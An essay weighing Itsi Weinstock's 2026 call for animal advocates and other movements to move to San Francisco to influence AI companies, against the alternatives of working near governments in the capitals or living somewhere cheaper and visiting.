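# Should Advocacy Movements Move to San Francisco to Influence AI?

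## The proposal, the city and the movements involved

In April 2026 Itsi Weinstock, the San Francisco lead of a donor group called Senterra Funders, told everyone in the animal movement to move to San Francisco. In *If you work in the Animal movement*, he asks even people who run large organisations elsewhere to move, and he asks organisations to set up bases there. He argues that AI companies in the city are gaining power and that advocates who live there can still influence what the people around those companies care about.

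Weinstock's essay can be dated to April 2026 because he wrote it for a competition that asked for essays written that month. Austin Chen (2026), in *Manifund Essay Prize*, announced the competition on 20 April on behalf of Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, and set a deadline of midnight on the 24th. Weinstock won first place in the category on building a community in San Francisco. By early May the city's effective altruism group, EA SF, was quoting his essay in its newsletter. Austin Chen (2026), in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, wrote that the argument applies beyond animals, and equally to groups that promote charitable giving and to the AI safety organisations in nearby Berkeley.

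The question is therefore whether advocacy movements in general should send people to live near the companies that build AI. An advocacy movement here means people and organisations who work together to change how society treats some group or problem. Some advocates would rather go to the capitals where governments write the rules. Others would stay where they are and visit when they have a reason to. Still others would avoid the companies altogether for fear of capture, in which critics come to serve the interests of those they set out to influence. Moving is only a first step, and much of the disagreement is about the theory of change, meaning the steps by which an action is supposed to produce the intended result.

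### Where the companies are

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general AI models. Two of the leading ones, Anthropic and OpenAI, have their headquarters in San Francisco. Anthropic makes Claude and is based in the city (Sos, 2026, *Anthropic to give $50M to charity, as it seeks $1.3 trillion valuation*). OpenAI makes ChatGPT and has gathered its offices in Mission Bay, a district on the city's eastern shore. According to Bisnow, a property news outlet, OpenAI took over 486,000 square feet from Uber in 2023 and leased another 315,000 in 2024. The Real Deal's *OpenAI surges past 1M sf of offices in SF* (2026) reports that a sublease of about 280,000 square feet in early 2026 brought the company's total in the city to more than a million.

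San Francisco fills the tip of a peninsula between the Pacific and San Francisco Bay. Berkeley is across the Bay to the east, over the Bay Bridge. Silicon Valley is a group of towns near the southern end of the Bay, including Menlo Park, Palo Alto and Mountain View, roughly thirty to forty miles from the city. People call the whole region the Bay Area, and they often say "San Francisco" when they mean all of it. This is understandable, since the distances are fairly short. Arena Magazine's *San Francisco Strikes Back* puts both Stanford University, next to Palo Alto, and the university at Berkeley less than an hour from the city. But the distances still matter to someone who hopes to meet engineers by chance, such as at the gym.

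Several other developers of advanced AI are in Silicon Valley. Google has its headquarters in Mountain View and Meta in Menlo Park. Elon Musk's xAI has its corporate offices in Palo Alto, according to CoStar's *Inside the real estate supporting SpaceX's growth ambitions*, though much of its industrial property is in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the parent company's principal executive offices in Starbase, Texas.

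Others are much further away. Google DeepMind, which builds Google's main models, has its headquarters in London. Among the leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba are based in Hangzhou and Moonshot AI is in Beijing.

A company's staff may also be spread well beyond its headquarters. In July 2026 Anthropic leased an entire 16-storey building in Manhattan. The Real Deal's *Anthropic finalizes Hudson Square 466K sf building lease* (2026) gives its size as 466,000 square feet, about thirty times the space the company already had in New York. OpenAI has been expanding in Silicon Valley as well as in Mission Bay. Somebody who moves to San Francisco lives close to the head offices of two frontier companies, a longish drive from a few more, and a flight from the rest. The companies' locations do not show who makes their decisions or who can constrain them.

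### The movements

The animal welfare movement tries to reduce the suffering of animals in human hands. The part of it involved here works mainly against factory farming, the industrial rearing of animals for food. It is small, with about 2,000 people and $300 million a year worldwide by Weinstock's count, and it depends on few donors. Senterra Funders has 49 members, who each give at least $250,000 a year to end factory farming. Under its earlier name, Farmed Animal Funders, the group estimated that its members supplied roughly 75% of all philanthropy in the field, which would be about $225 million of Weinstock's total. Weinstock himself works on the donor side of the movement. In a profile on Manifund, he says he aims to multiply the movement's funding by ten and work out what it should do about very advanced AI. That job gives him more reason than most advocates to want to live among newly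 rich technologists.

The AI safety movement consists of researchers, funders and campaigners who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. In rough notes in an appendix, Austin Chen guesses that it has perhaps 1,000 full-time members and that Anthropic employs about half of its technical researchers, weighted by talent. As the second guess suggests, the movement is unusual in that many of its members work for the companies that other members want to restrain. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* opens with some of those other members, who rallied against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office one Saturday in March. The movement has had a presence in the region since 2005, when the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute moved there.

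Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Its members compare causes by how much suffering or risk is at stake and how little attention each one gets, and both factory farming and dangerous AI rank near the top. This is the main reason people in the two movements know each other. Effective altruists donate to both and work in both. When Farmed Animal Funders reviewed its recruitment partway through one year, four of its five new members had some connection with effective altruism.

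In San Francisco, the AI safety and animal advocacy movements overlap at Mox, a shared office and events building at 1680 Mission Street that Manifund opened in February 2025. Manifund's *One year of Mox, and fundraising for year 2* (2026) describes it as the city's main AI safety incubator and its effective altruism community space, with 183 active members. Weinstock is a regular, as are the staff of Sentient Futures, a group concerned with what AI will mean for animals and other sentient beings. The group rents an office at Mox and held a three-day conference there in February 2026 for more than 350 people. Another of its events at Mox, *Cross-Movement Learning*, was a dinner and talk for 86 people on what AI safety advocates could learn from animal campaigns. The two movements have also begun to share a subject, since some animal advocates now want a say in how AI systems treat the interests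 of animals. Weinstock offers to help newcomers train as AI safety researchers for that purpose.

### Two kinds of nearness

A hub is a city where many people and organisations from one movement are based. Advocates who recommend moving to one tend to have two different benefits in mind. Nearness to targets means living close to the people whose decisions the movement wants to change. Clustering of allies means living close to other members of the movement, regardless of who else lives there.

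Suppose a campaigner rents a flat in Mission Bay, two streets from OpenAI, and knows no other campaigner in California. She can meet engineers socially, often at short notice, and learn what they worry about. But nobody reads her drafts, takes over when she is ill, or tells her that another group tried her idea last year and failed. Suppose a second campaigner shares an office with thirty others in a city that has no AI company. He has colleagues who criticise his work and a steady supply of recruits, but he has never met anyone who trains a model.

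His arrangement and hers need separate evidence. If researchers who share a building work together more, that is a reason for advocates to share one, but it doesn't show whether an engineer with a vegan friend will ever bring up the treatment of chickens at work. Similarly, a study showing that personal contact changes minds would support sending someone to live among the engineers, but it wouldn't show that thirty colleagues should go too. Allies can cluster anywhere, and in most places they would pay less rent. San Francisco has a special claim only if being near the targets matters a good deal, or if enough allies already live there that starting again elsewhere would be wasteful.

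The AI safety movement is a real case of allies clustering in one city while the companies work in another. In *Fundraising for Mox coworking and events in SF*, Austin recalls wondering why so much of the important work on AI happened in San Francisco when all the AI safety hubs were in Berkeley. He asked people at several of the Berkeley hubs, including Constellation, Lighthaven and FAR Labs, and none had a good answer. They agreed that a San Francisco hub made sense and hoped somebody else would start one, so he opened Mox. A commenter on his post said that people travel between the two cities less than one might expect. This is one person's impression, but if it is right, the movement had built a dense cluster of allies near the companies without having much everyday contact with them.

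Even on the San Francisco side of the bridge, many of the AI companies are not within walking distance of Mission Street, which Mox counts as a drawback in its planning notes for the building. Mox also mentions in the notes that METR, an organisation that tests what advanced AI models can do, was thinking of taking offices in the city's financial district to be very close to the major companies. The people who organise these spaces evidently believe that a mile or two makes a difference, but whether it does is an empirical question.

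Manifund's *Hackathon and co-working space for animal advocates in SF*, a funding proposal, says that the Bay Area has one of the highest densities of animal advocates anywhere, but that most of them work remotely and seldom meet in person. The organisers are seeking money and so have an interest in describing a need, but their account is still a reminder that living in the same area does not by itself lead advocates to work together or make friends at Anthropic.

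Weinstock appeals to both benefits without separating them. He urges advocates to befriend the people of the city, which is an argument for being near targets. His example of the AI safety movement, with its many buildings around the Bay and its faster communication, mostly concerns clustering, much of which took place in Berkeley. He also credits those buildings with a huge influence on the city, which may be true but needs separate evidence.

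### One person, some people, or most of a movement

The essay is also unclear about how many people should go. Weinstock first addresses a single reader: "You need to move to San Francisco." A few paragraphs later, he says that doing this properly means moving "huge chunks of the movement". Then, in a postscript, he allows people to remain in Washington DC or China, and maybe in India or Brazil. With these exceptions, the plan is more like one large base with several outposts.

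Whether a particular person should move depends on their skills, whether they can get a visa, and what they would leave behind. What matters is their counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if they move and what would happen if they didn't. A fundraiser who could meet donors every week has a stronger case for moving than an investigator who films conditions on farms in another country.

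A movement that only wants coverage in the city can need very few people there. Twenty people would be 1% of the animal movement on Weinstock's count. In his comments on the prize essays, Austin Chen writes that effective altruists who took San Francisco seriously would put ten organisers there of the calibre of Andy Masley, who is known for building up the effective altruism group in Washington. Chen says they have none there now. Ten organisers is a far more modest request than the one in the essay to which he gave first prize.

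Relocating most of the animal advocacy movement would mean a thousand or more people leaving the places where the farms, the food companies and most of the legislatures are. Someone would have to estimate what would be lost from the work that stopped.

An answer at one of these scales does not carry over to the others, because the value of a move changes with the number of people who make it. The benefits of clustering probably grow as people arrive, at least for a while, since each newcomer is a possible colleague for everyone else. Nearness to targets is more likely to suffer, because engineers have limited free time and later advocates will find most of it taken. Even clustering seems to have limits. *The SF Bay Area* (Ruby, 2020) collects remarks from an earlier argument among the rationalists about moving to the region. The rationalists are a community interested in clear reasoning and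 AI risk, and the AI safety movement drew many of its members from them. One remark describes newcomers who had been promised a community and found everyone competing for the time of a few well-connected people.

People had been having that argument since at least 2016, and it too mixed what was good for the individual with what was good for the community. The most favourable figure in Ruby's collection comes from the 2017 impact report of the Center for Applied Rationality, a Bay Area organisation that ran workshops on reasoning. In that report, having moved to the region because of the organisation was one of the strongest predictors that a participant's expected impact had increased. This evidence is only about individuals and is not very strong, since the participants who were willing to move were probably the most committed to begin with. It also leaves out the effects on the local groups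 they left.

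## The case for moving to San Francisco

Weinstock wrote his essay as an appeal, and he makes the argument in passing, between pleas to come. Put in order, it consists of six claims:

1. Power is concentrating in a few companies. They are taking over one industry after another, and would go on doing so even if AI stopped improving.
2. People in San Francisco decide what happens with that power. If they want to end factory farming, they will end it.
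3. What these people care about depends on the culture of the city and on who their friends are.
4. Advocates can change that culture by living there, working on interesting things and making friends.
5. The period in which they can do this is short.
6. Moving would do more for animals than whatever advocates are doing now.

The argument is likely to appeal most to people who feel how small the animal movement is. Weinstock counts about 2,000 people and $300 million a year, or $150,000 a person, which has to cover salaries, offices, investigations and campaigns. San Francisco is a city of 800,000 where he says billions of dollars flow every day, and its residents have put many billions into ideas before. He wants ending factory farming to be one of those ideas. Advocates would do this by convincing residents that their work is "cool, valuable, and effective", and by being people the residents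 like.

He also thinks effective altruists have done some of the work already by making concern for animals familiar in the city, so newcomers would build on their work. He dreaded leaving Australia, where he had music, wine and friends of several decades, and he found the technology scene short of culture. But he thinks this shortage is also an advantage, because a few newcomers can have a large effect on a city without much culture.

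Weinstock's best evidence for this is effective altruism, which shows that a small group can spread an unusual concern among people who build AI. If all 2,000 animal advocates moved, they would still be only 0.25% of San Francisco's population. But many effective altruists went to work at the AI companies, which is different from befriending people who work there. Weinstock allows for that route by offering to train newcomers as AI safety researchers, though most of his essay is about friendship and parties.

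The number of animals at stake also strengthens Weinstock's case. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a thousand advocates moved and together raised the chance that people in the city would end factory farming by one percentage point. With a hundred billion animals farmed each year, that would spare an expected billion animals for every year that factory farming would otherwise have continued, or a million per advocate. Few jobs in the movement can match that. If the increase were a thousandth as large, each advocate's share would be a thousand animals a year, and a competent campaigner could probably do better without moving. Weinstock doesn't estimate the increase, and it is hard to see how he could.

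Near the end, Weinstock borrows a story from the blogger Scott Alexander. A woman gave Jesus a cloth to wipe his face on the way to the crucifixion. She became St Veronica, with a feast day and many paintings, while everyone has forgotten the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem. Alexander argues that greatness is easy to achieve at such a moment, and Weinstock adds that Veronica had to be in Jerusalem to achieve it. But the rest of the crowd was there too, and hardly any of them did anything that people remember.

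The postscript complicates the claim that people in this one city decide the future. Weinstock doesn't explain why he lists Washington, China, India and Brazil as possible exceptions. Washington is presumably there because governments have power over AI companies, and China because it has its own AI companies. Neither reason fits India or Brazil very well. They are probably included because of the number of animals they farm, but if that is reason enough to stay in a country, the list should be longer.

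### The missing mechanism

One commenter on the essay asked how advocates living in the same city as AI developers would help animals: "What's the actual mechanism for how that helps?" Another agreed with Will Kiely that the theory of change was unclear, and with Abraham Rowe that the essay was "hypey" and reminiscent of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and major donor to effective altruist causes whose exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022 and who was later convicted of fraud. This commenter was careful not to accuse Weinstock of doing anything deliberately.

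In the essay, Weinstock partly concedes the point about the mechanism. He tells readers he has no specific job for them and that they will need some grit to work out what the plan is.

Weinstock describes only the first steps by which moving to San Francisco could help end factory farming. An advocate moves to the city and befriends an engineer at OpenAI, who comes to care about chickens. He doesn't explain the steps after that. The engineer would have to act, for example by giving money, raising the subject at work or changing how a model behaves. Unless she only gave money, her colleagues and managers would have to go along with it. The change would then have to reach farms.

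The competition may partly explain the gap. Manifund asked entrants how to create a flourishing EA and AI safety scene in San Francisco, and introduced the question by stating that "the race to build AI is going on in SF", so entrants didn't have to show that the city mattered. Austin Chen, the judge, called Weinstock's argument short and straightforward and said he had little to add. Chen was already sympathetic to it, since he had opened Mox in the city for much the same reasons. The category's bonus prize was a Mox membership.

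Other people have proposed ways to fill in the missing steps, and some of them were doing so before Weinstock wrote.

### Introductions

People who live in San Francisco may get introductions that they wouldn't get elsewhere. Sentient Futures has built a residency on this idea for people who want to work on the welfare of animals or of AIs that might be sentient. Residents stay for two weeks to six months. The organisation covers their housing, a desk and weekday lunches, and gives stipends to those who need them. It considers its introductions to AI companies, biotech founders, researchers and funders the most important part of the residency. The founding resident started on 1 April 2026, and the organisers planned for a summer group to start around mid-June.

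The organisers suggest that residents could help build benchmarks, which are standard tests of how AI models behave, or teach models to reason about non-human minds. Residents could also work on policy for driverless cars, or on genetic changes that might reduce animals' suffering.

Sentient Futures calls the residency a bet that being in San Francisco opens up opportunities that "can't be replicated remotely". Its evidence so far is mainly its own experience. The organisers write that they find new chances to work with AI and biotech companies every day, and that the number of people willing to consider animals in their work has surprised them. This gives some support to the claim that advocates can change what people in the city care about. But it comes from an advertisement for the programme, and engineers can be open-minded in conversation without changing their work. The organisers don't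 name a company that did something differently as a result.

The listing for *AI for Animals Meetup (SF)* gives a small example of the access that supporters of moving have in mind. It advertised an evening for people who want to use technology to help animals, with a short question-and-answer session with Robin Larson of Anthropic. Someone who agrees to spend an evening with animal advocates is probably already sympathetic, so the meetup is weak evidence that being nearby changes minds. But a sympathetic insider may be exactly the person the advocates need to know.

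An introduction requires only a host who knows people and a guest who can turn up. If a two-week stay is worth a place on the programme, the residency is a better argument for a well-organised visit than for giving up a home in Australia. Sentient Futures does much of its other work online, including through a Slack community of more than 1,500 people. It wants residents who can make something of a vague opportunity and doesn't require them to come from the animal movement, so it could fill its places without taking campaigners away from work elsewhere. Weinstock, by contrast, wants the people who run the organisations.

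### A shared building

Advocates who move could get more done if they worked in the same place. Mox and Sentient Futures have proposed an animal welfare hub in the Mox building and asked for $186,000 to run it for a year. Sentient Futures would lead the programme, and Mox would handle the rooms and logistics. They argue that the Bay Area's many animal advocates have almost nowhere to gather, whereas AI safety people have Constellation, Lighthaven and Mox. The sum is not much more than the movement spends per member each year, so the hub would not have to achieve much to be worth trying.

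Mox could also help with visas, which are an obstacle for many of the people Weinstock wants to attract. It already hosts foreign fellows on the J-1, a US visa for exchange visitors, and has looked into whether animal welfare would qualify as a category and thinks it would.

Constance Li, who founded Sentient Futures, ran a smaller project in 2025. Her proposal on Manifund said that part of her theory of change was "just convincing our friends/collaborators to move to the Bay". She later reported that she had rented an office at Mox for $3,200 a month, held three public co-working days and about five parties, and hosted many guests. A handful of the guests took out memberships and became, in her words, "permanent fixtures in the Bay". This is decent evidence that welcoming people to a shared office can persuade a few of them to stay. Li had warned beforehand that a few organisations might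 end up doing most of the co-working. She did not report any effects on an AI company, though that may be too much to expect from one rented office.

The hub mostly brings allies together. The events that Mox cites to show demand include a discussion of rescuing beagles from a breeding facility called Ridglan Farms, a conversation with the campaigner Leah Garcés, and a talk on animal advocacy in China. These events are useful to advocates, but an AI engineer has no obvious reason to attend. They would be just as useful in another city with enough advocates.

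Attracting the engineers has been harder. In its planning notes, Mox writes that one original hope was for AI company staff to use the building on nights and weekends, and admits that it is "not doing a great job" of this. Company researchers do come when they have a reason to. Manifund reports that research scholars from Anthropic previewed an unpublished paper there on misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their makers didn't intend. But Weinstock's plan depends on company staff staying for dinner, and visiting speakers leave after their talks.

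Mox also presents its tolerance of activism, including direct action and civil disobedience, as a reason to put the hub there. Many animal advocates would welcome that, but it fits poorly with a plan to win over engineers by befriending them. An engineer may not want to socialize in a building where other people are planning to block the entrance to her office.

Moving across the world for this building is also risky, because members of a movement that gathers in one building depend on the landlord's finances and, to some extent, on the landlord's reputation. In the autumn of 2026, Austin Chen estimated that Manifund, which runs Mox, had about $400,000 in unrestricted funds, enough for three to six months, and he attributed the drain mainly to Mox. *Work at Manifund or Mox* (Carol N, 2026) put the Mox team at about four people and named a director among the staff it might hire. Manifund's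 own hiring then led to a dispute. *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) disclosed that "Carol" was the pen name of Ellison, a former executive in Bankman-Fried's businesses who had served a prison sentence for her part in the fraud. Chen later wrote that he hoped to regain the trust of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations.

### Attitudes across the city

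Chris Leong, whose essay placed second to Weinstock's, describes a way to influence AI that doesn't depend on any particular introduction. In the essay's main passage, which Chen quotes in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, Leong says that organisers in most cities mainly look for talent, so what matters is how many people go on to work in the field. In San Francisco, he says, organisers should also care about the views of people who don't, because "the values in the watersupply in SF will impact how AI is built".

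Suppose a hundred people attend a talk on AI safety and two of them later make a career of it. An organiser in Manchester counts those two and mostly disregards the other ninety-eight. In San Francisco, some of the ninety-eight build AI models, live with someone who does, or invest in the companies, and they may go back to work with a slightly different idea of what a responsible product looks like. The same talk is worth more in San Francisco only if enough of the audience is close to the work and their opinions have some effect on what they build.

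Leong was writing mainly about AI safety, but the reasoning holds for any cause concerned with how AI should behave. An engineer who has heard a good talk on whether fish feel pain might notice when a model gives a careless answer about it. Of all the proposals, Leong's best supports Weinstock's claims about culture, because it gives a reason why a broad change in attitudes would matter in San Francisco and hardly at all in most other cities. It is still a hypothesis, and Leong doesn't point to a product that came out differently because of what people in San Francisco believed.

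When Austin Chen returned to the essay some months later for a reading group, he endorsed all five activities that Leong recommends: large public events, an online community, a conference, an introductory course and individual advice. But he was unsure who would come. The people most worth reaching work at Anthropic or OpenAI, or perhaps in city government and policy, and they are very busy and already have plenty of excellent parties, talks and conferences to choose from. Chen finds it fairly easy to get a hundred people to a talk, but much harder to get the hundred most relevant people. He has experience with this, as Mox hosted 377 events in its first year.

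The competition will get worse if campaigners for animals, the global poor and AI safety all take Weinstock's advice at once. Leong's plan also depends much more on money and a few very good organisers than on many people moving.

### What the proposals take for granted

Sentient Futures, Mox and Leong start from much the same view of San Francisco as Weinstock, so these proposals add no evidence that power is concentrating in a few companies or that the people who will use that power live in the city. If governments, or a few executives who don't attend the city's social events, made the important decisions about AI, an advocate could do everything these proposals recommend and still have little effect.

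Weinstock also gives all his readers the same advice, that moving is probably the best thing they will ever do for animals, without comparing it with the work they do now. Some of them presumably do work that would stop if they left. Others could do the same job from San Francisco, and for them the main drawbacks are rent and homesickness.

Finally, Weinstock asserts, but does not show, that there is only a narrow period in which to influence the city, and this counts against part of his own plan. A few paragraphs later he says that turning San Francisco into the place that ended factory farming "will take time". If the window closes in two years, an organisation that spends the first year on visas, leases and recruitment has used up half of it. A short window is a much stronger reason to move for people who can come quickly and already know what they want to do there, such as a researcher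 with a job offer, than for a whole organisation.

### The AI safety movement as a model

Direct Action Everywhere (2015), an animal rights network, made a similar call to animal activists earlier. It argued that a movement grows when its activists concentrate instead of dispersing, and cited the Occupy Wall Street protests, which began with a few dozen people in one park. Weinstock's model is the AI safety movement, which he says grew in a few years from a few scattered researchers into an influential "behemoth".

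Yet he was answering a question from Manifund that assumed nearly the opposite: "So why is the AI safety scene here so weak?" Manifund suggested that entrants learn from Berkeley, London and Washington. Six weeks earlier, it had called Mox "a primary nexus" for the AI safety community in San Francisco, but it did so in an appeal for donations.

Both descriptions can be true, because most of the movement's buildings are across the Bay in Berkeley. Mox says this is part of the reason it has so few AI safety organisations as tenants. But if the movement became influential while its scene in the city was weak, the influence must have come from somewhere else. Perhaps it came from members who took jobs at the companies. Perhaps Berkeley is near enough, in which case advocates could live on either side of the Bay. Or perhaps the movement has less influence than Weinstock believes. None of these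 explanations involves a large crowd of advocates living in San Francisco and befriending the locals.

Supporters of the move could see this weakness as an opportunity, since the AI safety movement never properly tried San Francisco and animal advocates could be the first to do so. This is reasonable, but it means Weinstock's plan has no model to follow, and the first people to move would be testing whether it works.

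The organisers in the city had also not settled what a stronger scene would be for. In its planning notes, Mox considers both bringing company staff and AI safety people together at happy hours, conferences and karaoke nights, and building an independent counterweight to the companies, with protests and a think tank. Weinstock's plan depends on friendships with company staff, but an advocate could accept his invitation and move into the same building for almost the opposite reason, to help build the counterweight.

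## The case for going to the capitals, or for staying put

An advocate can accept nearly everything Weinstock believes about AI and still decide against moving to San Francisco. If a few companies are gaining unusual power, she may want to live near the governments that can restrain them. Or she may think a few weeks in San Francisco would give her most of what it offers, and that she should spend the rest of her time working somewhere cheap.

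### Where the binding rules are made

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *The US AI policy landscape*, suggests that the US government may be the single most important actor in how AI develops. Only Congress can pass binding national laws. An office in the Department of Commerce controls exports of advanced AI chips, and the White House could respond to a sudden AI crisis within hours. Advocates who win a law don't need the support of engineers at companies like OpenAI, because the companies have to obey it. But governments don't have to use their powers, and even bills with majority support can stall in Congress for years.

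The companies could not easily escape by moving abroad. According to *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, staff could go, but the companies couldn't take their intellectual property, their money or enough chips, so a company that left would probably lose its lead. A commenter adds that American venture capital investment reached $340 billion in 2025, compared with $58 billion in Europe.

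80,000 Hours also advises people to build contacts and knowledge early, because the chance to change policy can come suddenly. Congress passed meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, his 1906 novel about the Chicago stockyards. When COVID-19 arrived, politicians turned to specialists who had worked on biosecurity for years. People who take up an issue only when everybody is talking about it may be too late. Weinstock makes much the same argument about San Francisco.

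The head of the French think tank CeSIA makes a more forceful case for the capitals in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from the summer of 2026. The essay argues that good safety measures already exist, but companies and governments don't apply them because few of the people who make AI policy believe there is a serious problem. CeSIA's head estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 key policymakers worldwide have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. In the US Congress, 40 members (about 7%) have publicly discussed very general AI or the loss of control over it, up from a handful in early 2023, but only about three of them seem willing to push for safety even if it hurts them.

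Several of these estimates come from the author's own meetings. The author also runs an organisation that does this kind of work, and so has an interest in persuading funders that it matters, as the author acknowledges.

The case for sending more people to the capitals is strongest where hardly anyone is doing the work already. CeSIA's head knows of perhaps five people in France who meet policymakers and journalists about the dangers of AI. Leicht's *The Flood* finds only a handful of AI safety advocacy organisations in Washington. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society, according to figures from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory cited by CeSIA's head. One more advocate would make a much larger difference to a group of five than to the crowd already in San Francisco.

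There is also some evidence that this work can succeed. *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) describes how the campaign group ControlAI approached British politicians, mostly by cold email. In little more than a year it briefed over 150 lawmakers, and 112 of them backed its campaign on binding regulation and the risk of extinction. Lawmakers can back a campaign without acting on it, so this is still some way from a law. But it is a more definite result than any the San Francisco organisers have reported.

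Visiting a capital now and then may not be enough. CeSIA's head thinks one half-hour meeting with a minister's adviser achieves almost nothing, and that officials take up a problem only after hearing about it several times from people who don't work together. Senior colleagues would say somebody was already covering a particular institution, when in fact one person had given one talk there in 2023.

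Animal advocates can't use this argument unchanged, because it depends on having measures ready for governments to adopt. CeSIA's head accepts that more research is the right response to open questions, such as whether digital minds are sentient. How an AI model should weigh a chicken's interests is probably another open question. An advocate who wants a ban on cages does have a measure ready and a good reason to live near a legislature, but that reason doesn't depend on AI.

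Even a campaigner with a bill to promote may not need to live in the capital. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) quotes Chris Lehane of OpenAI, who says politicians claim to lead but mostly follow voters, and move quickly when they see opinion shift. If he is right, an advocate might do as much good in a closely fought district as on Capitol Hill. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to developing the most powerful AI systems, already works partly this way. According to a summary of *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, its local organisers gather for lobbying training, meetings and a protest, and also follow up repeatedly with their representatives and recruit at festivals.

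Newcomers to Washington from little-known groups also have to earn credibility. In *AI Is a New Input in Young People's Career Calculus*, a writer who helps train congressional staff explains that most people there get theirs from the institution they work for. The writer finds that people in Washington talk more about AI's limitations than its possibilities, so an advocate who arrives with San Francisco's expectations may have to spend some time defending them.

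Washington and San Francisco are also less separate than a choice between them suggests. OpenAI has planned a workshop in its Washington office where lawmakers can try its products, according to Hoodline's *OpenAI turns Penn Quarter office into AI showroom for power brokers* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests advanced AI models, has offices in Washington and downtown San Francisco, according to Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026). *my week with the AI populists* describes taking the nonstop flight from San Francisco to the airport nearest the Capitol. That flight exists only because Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco in Congress, obtained an exemption from a 1966 rule on long flights. An advocate who lives in either city can fairly easily spend a week in the other.

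### A different city for each cause

Effective altruists had an earlier version of this argument in 2022, under the slogan "Say nay to the Bay". Their movement had two main centres, the Bay Area and Oxford, mostly because early members happened to live there. Critics of the Bay proposed centring the American movement on the East Coast instead. They argued that people working on AI could stay in California, but those working on preventing pandemics belonged in Boston or Baltimore, and those working on policy belonged in Washington. Animal advocates already had a large presence in New York.

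An animal advocate who followed this advice in 2022 would have gone to New York. Weinstock is in effect claiming that AI has changed the answer, and that the best city for animal advocacy is now the best city for influencing AI. The older argument doesn't refute his, since under it people who want to influence AI should be near the companies. But it does mean he has to show that influencing AI is now a large enough part of helping animals to decide where the whole movement lives.

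The 2022 proposal drew some good objections. One was that the number of causes based on the East Coast matters less than how many people work on each. Another was that Boston, New York and Washington are too far apart to be one hub, because people in a hub should be able to meet every week. Supporters had also promised that effective altruists would save money by leaving the Bay, and a critic replied that if money mattered that much, they should all move to the countryside.

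In *Location discussion takeaways*, part of a 2020 discussion among rationalists, one contributor argues that concentration helps people get work done while dispersion helps them recruit. It would be useful to have every organisation in one city, but also to have a healthy group near every major university. That is a reason to put offices together and leave many members where they are.

### Why hubs are hard to move

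People who dislike the Bay Area have often found that they can't persuade anyone else to leave it. Organisations stay because the funders and other organisations are there, which makes the area a Schelling point, a choice people settle on because they expect others to do the same. Barcelona might be cheaper and more pleasant, but the first organisation to move there would be alone. A move would work only if several large organisations agreed to go together, and one participant in the 2022 discussion thought this could take weeks or months of staff time at each of them.

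In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, seriously considered moving from Berkeley to Bellingham, a small city in Washington State, or to Peekskill, a town north of New York City. In an update to *MIRI location optimization and related topics discussion*, it said it would stay in the Bay Area unless it found a new reason to leave. An effective altruist later cited this as proof that an established community is too important to give up, but MIRI gave a different main reason. It had become less sure of its strategy and didn't want to pay for a move based on a guess about what it would look like in two or five years. It also expected some of its staff to live and work elsewhere.

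Commenters gave other reasons to stay in a hub. One, who appears to have worked at Open Philanthropy, then a large funder of AI safety research, warned that MIRI would struggle to hire good people so far from a major city. Others pointed out that a town "an hour from New York" can be two hours or more from a specific destination in the city, which matters to anyone who plans to live outside a hub and visit.

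This reply supports the AI safety movement's case more than Weinstock's. AI safety organisations and their funders are already in the Bay Area, so they have a good reason to stay. The animal movement is scattered, and he is asking it to make the kind of large, coordinated move that is hard to arrange. Some animal advocates already live in the Bay Area, but Manifund noted that they seldom meet, so a newcomer would find far less of a hub than an AI safety researcher finds in Berkeley.

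### Living somewhere cheap and visiting

Several people had urged matthes to move to the Bay Area, and *most EAs should probably not be living in high cost-of-living (HCOL) areas* (2026) explains why they failed. The author spent some years in Oxford and now lives in Sheffield, in the north of England, where a one-bedroom flat cost £70,000. London is two hours away by train, and housing there would cost three to six times as much.

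For matthes, the main benefit of cheap housing is freedom, because people with savings can start an organisation that may fail, take longer over a job search, or learn a new skill. matthes thinks most people overestimate how much they gain from living in an effective altruist hub, "especially after the first 1-3 months". Many of matthes's friends in hubs work from home most days and go to two or fewer events a month. When they use a shared office, they often barely talk to anyone. matthes also suspects that groupthink is more common in the largest hubs.

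As an alternative, matthes proposes living somewhere affordable and visiting for conferences, or when changing jobs or raising money. The proposal makes exceptions for people early in their careers, people whose colleagues all work in one place, people who lose motivation away from the community, and people who benefit greatly from hearing rumours early, as some in AI safety do.

All this is one person's impression, as matthes acknowledges, and it concerns the benefits of living among allies. Three months may be too short to become close friends with an engineer at Anthropic, as Weinstock's plan requires, even if it is long enough to meet most of the effective altruists in a city. Nobody in the discussion offered research on how much personal contact it takes to change someone's mind.

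Lorenzo Buonanno, who used to agree with matthes, replied that even fewer than two events a month comes to ten or twenty a year, which is a lot, and that a few good conversations a week in a shared office also add up. His point is fair, because matthes's friends could waste most of their time in a hub and still meet far more people than they would in Sheffield.

A commenter called ElliotTep moved home to Melbourne after living in two hubs, Oxford for six months and London for four years, and he suspects that his impact has dropped a good deal. He still goes to conferences once or twice a year, but he misses the deeper connections and the better conversations at work. Some of the loss comes from Melbourne's distance and wouldn't apply in Sheffield, since few employers in the movement want to hire someone in such a different time zone.

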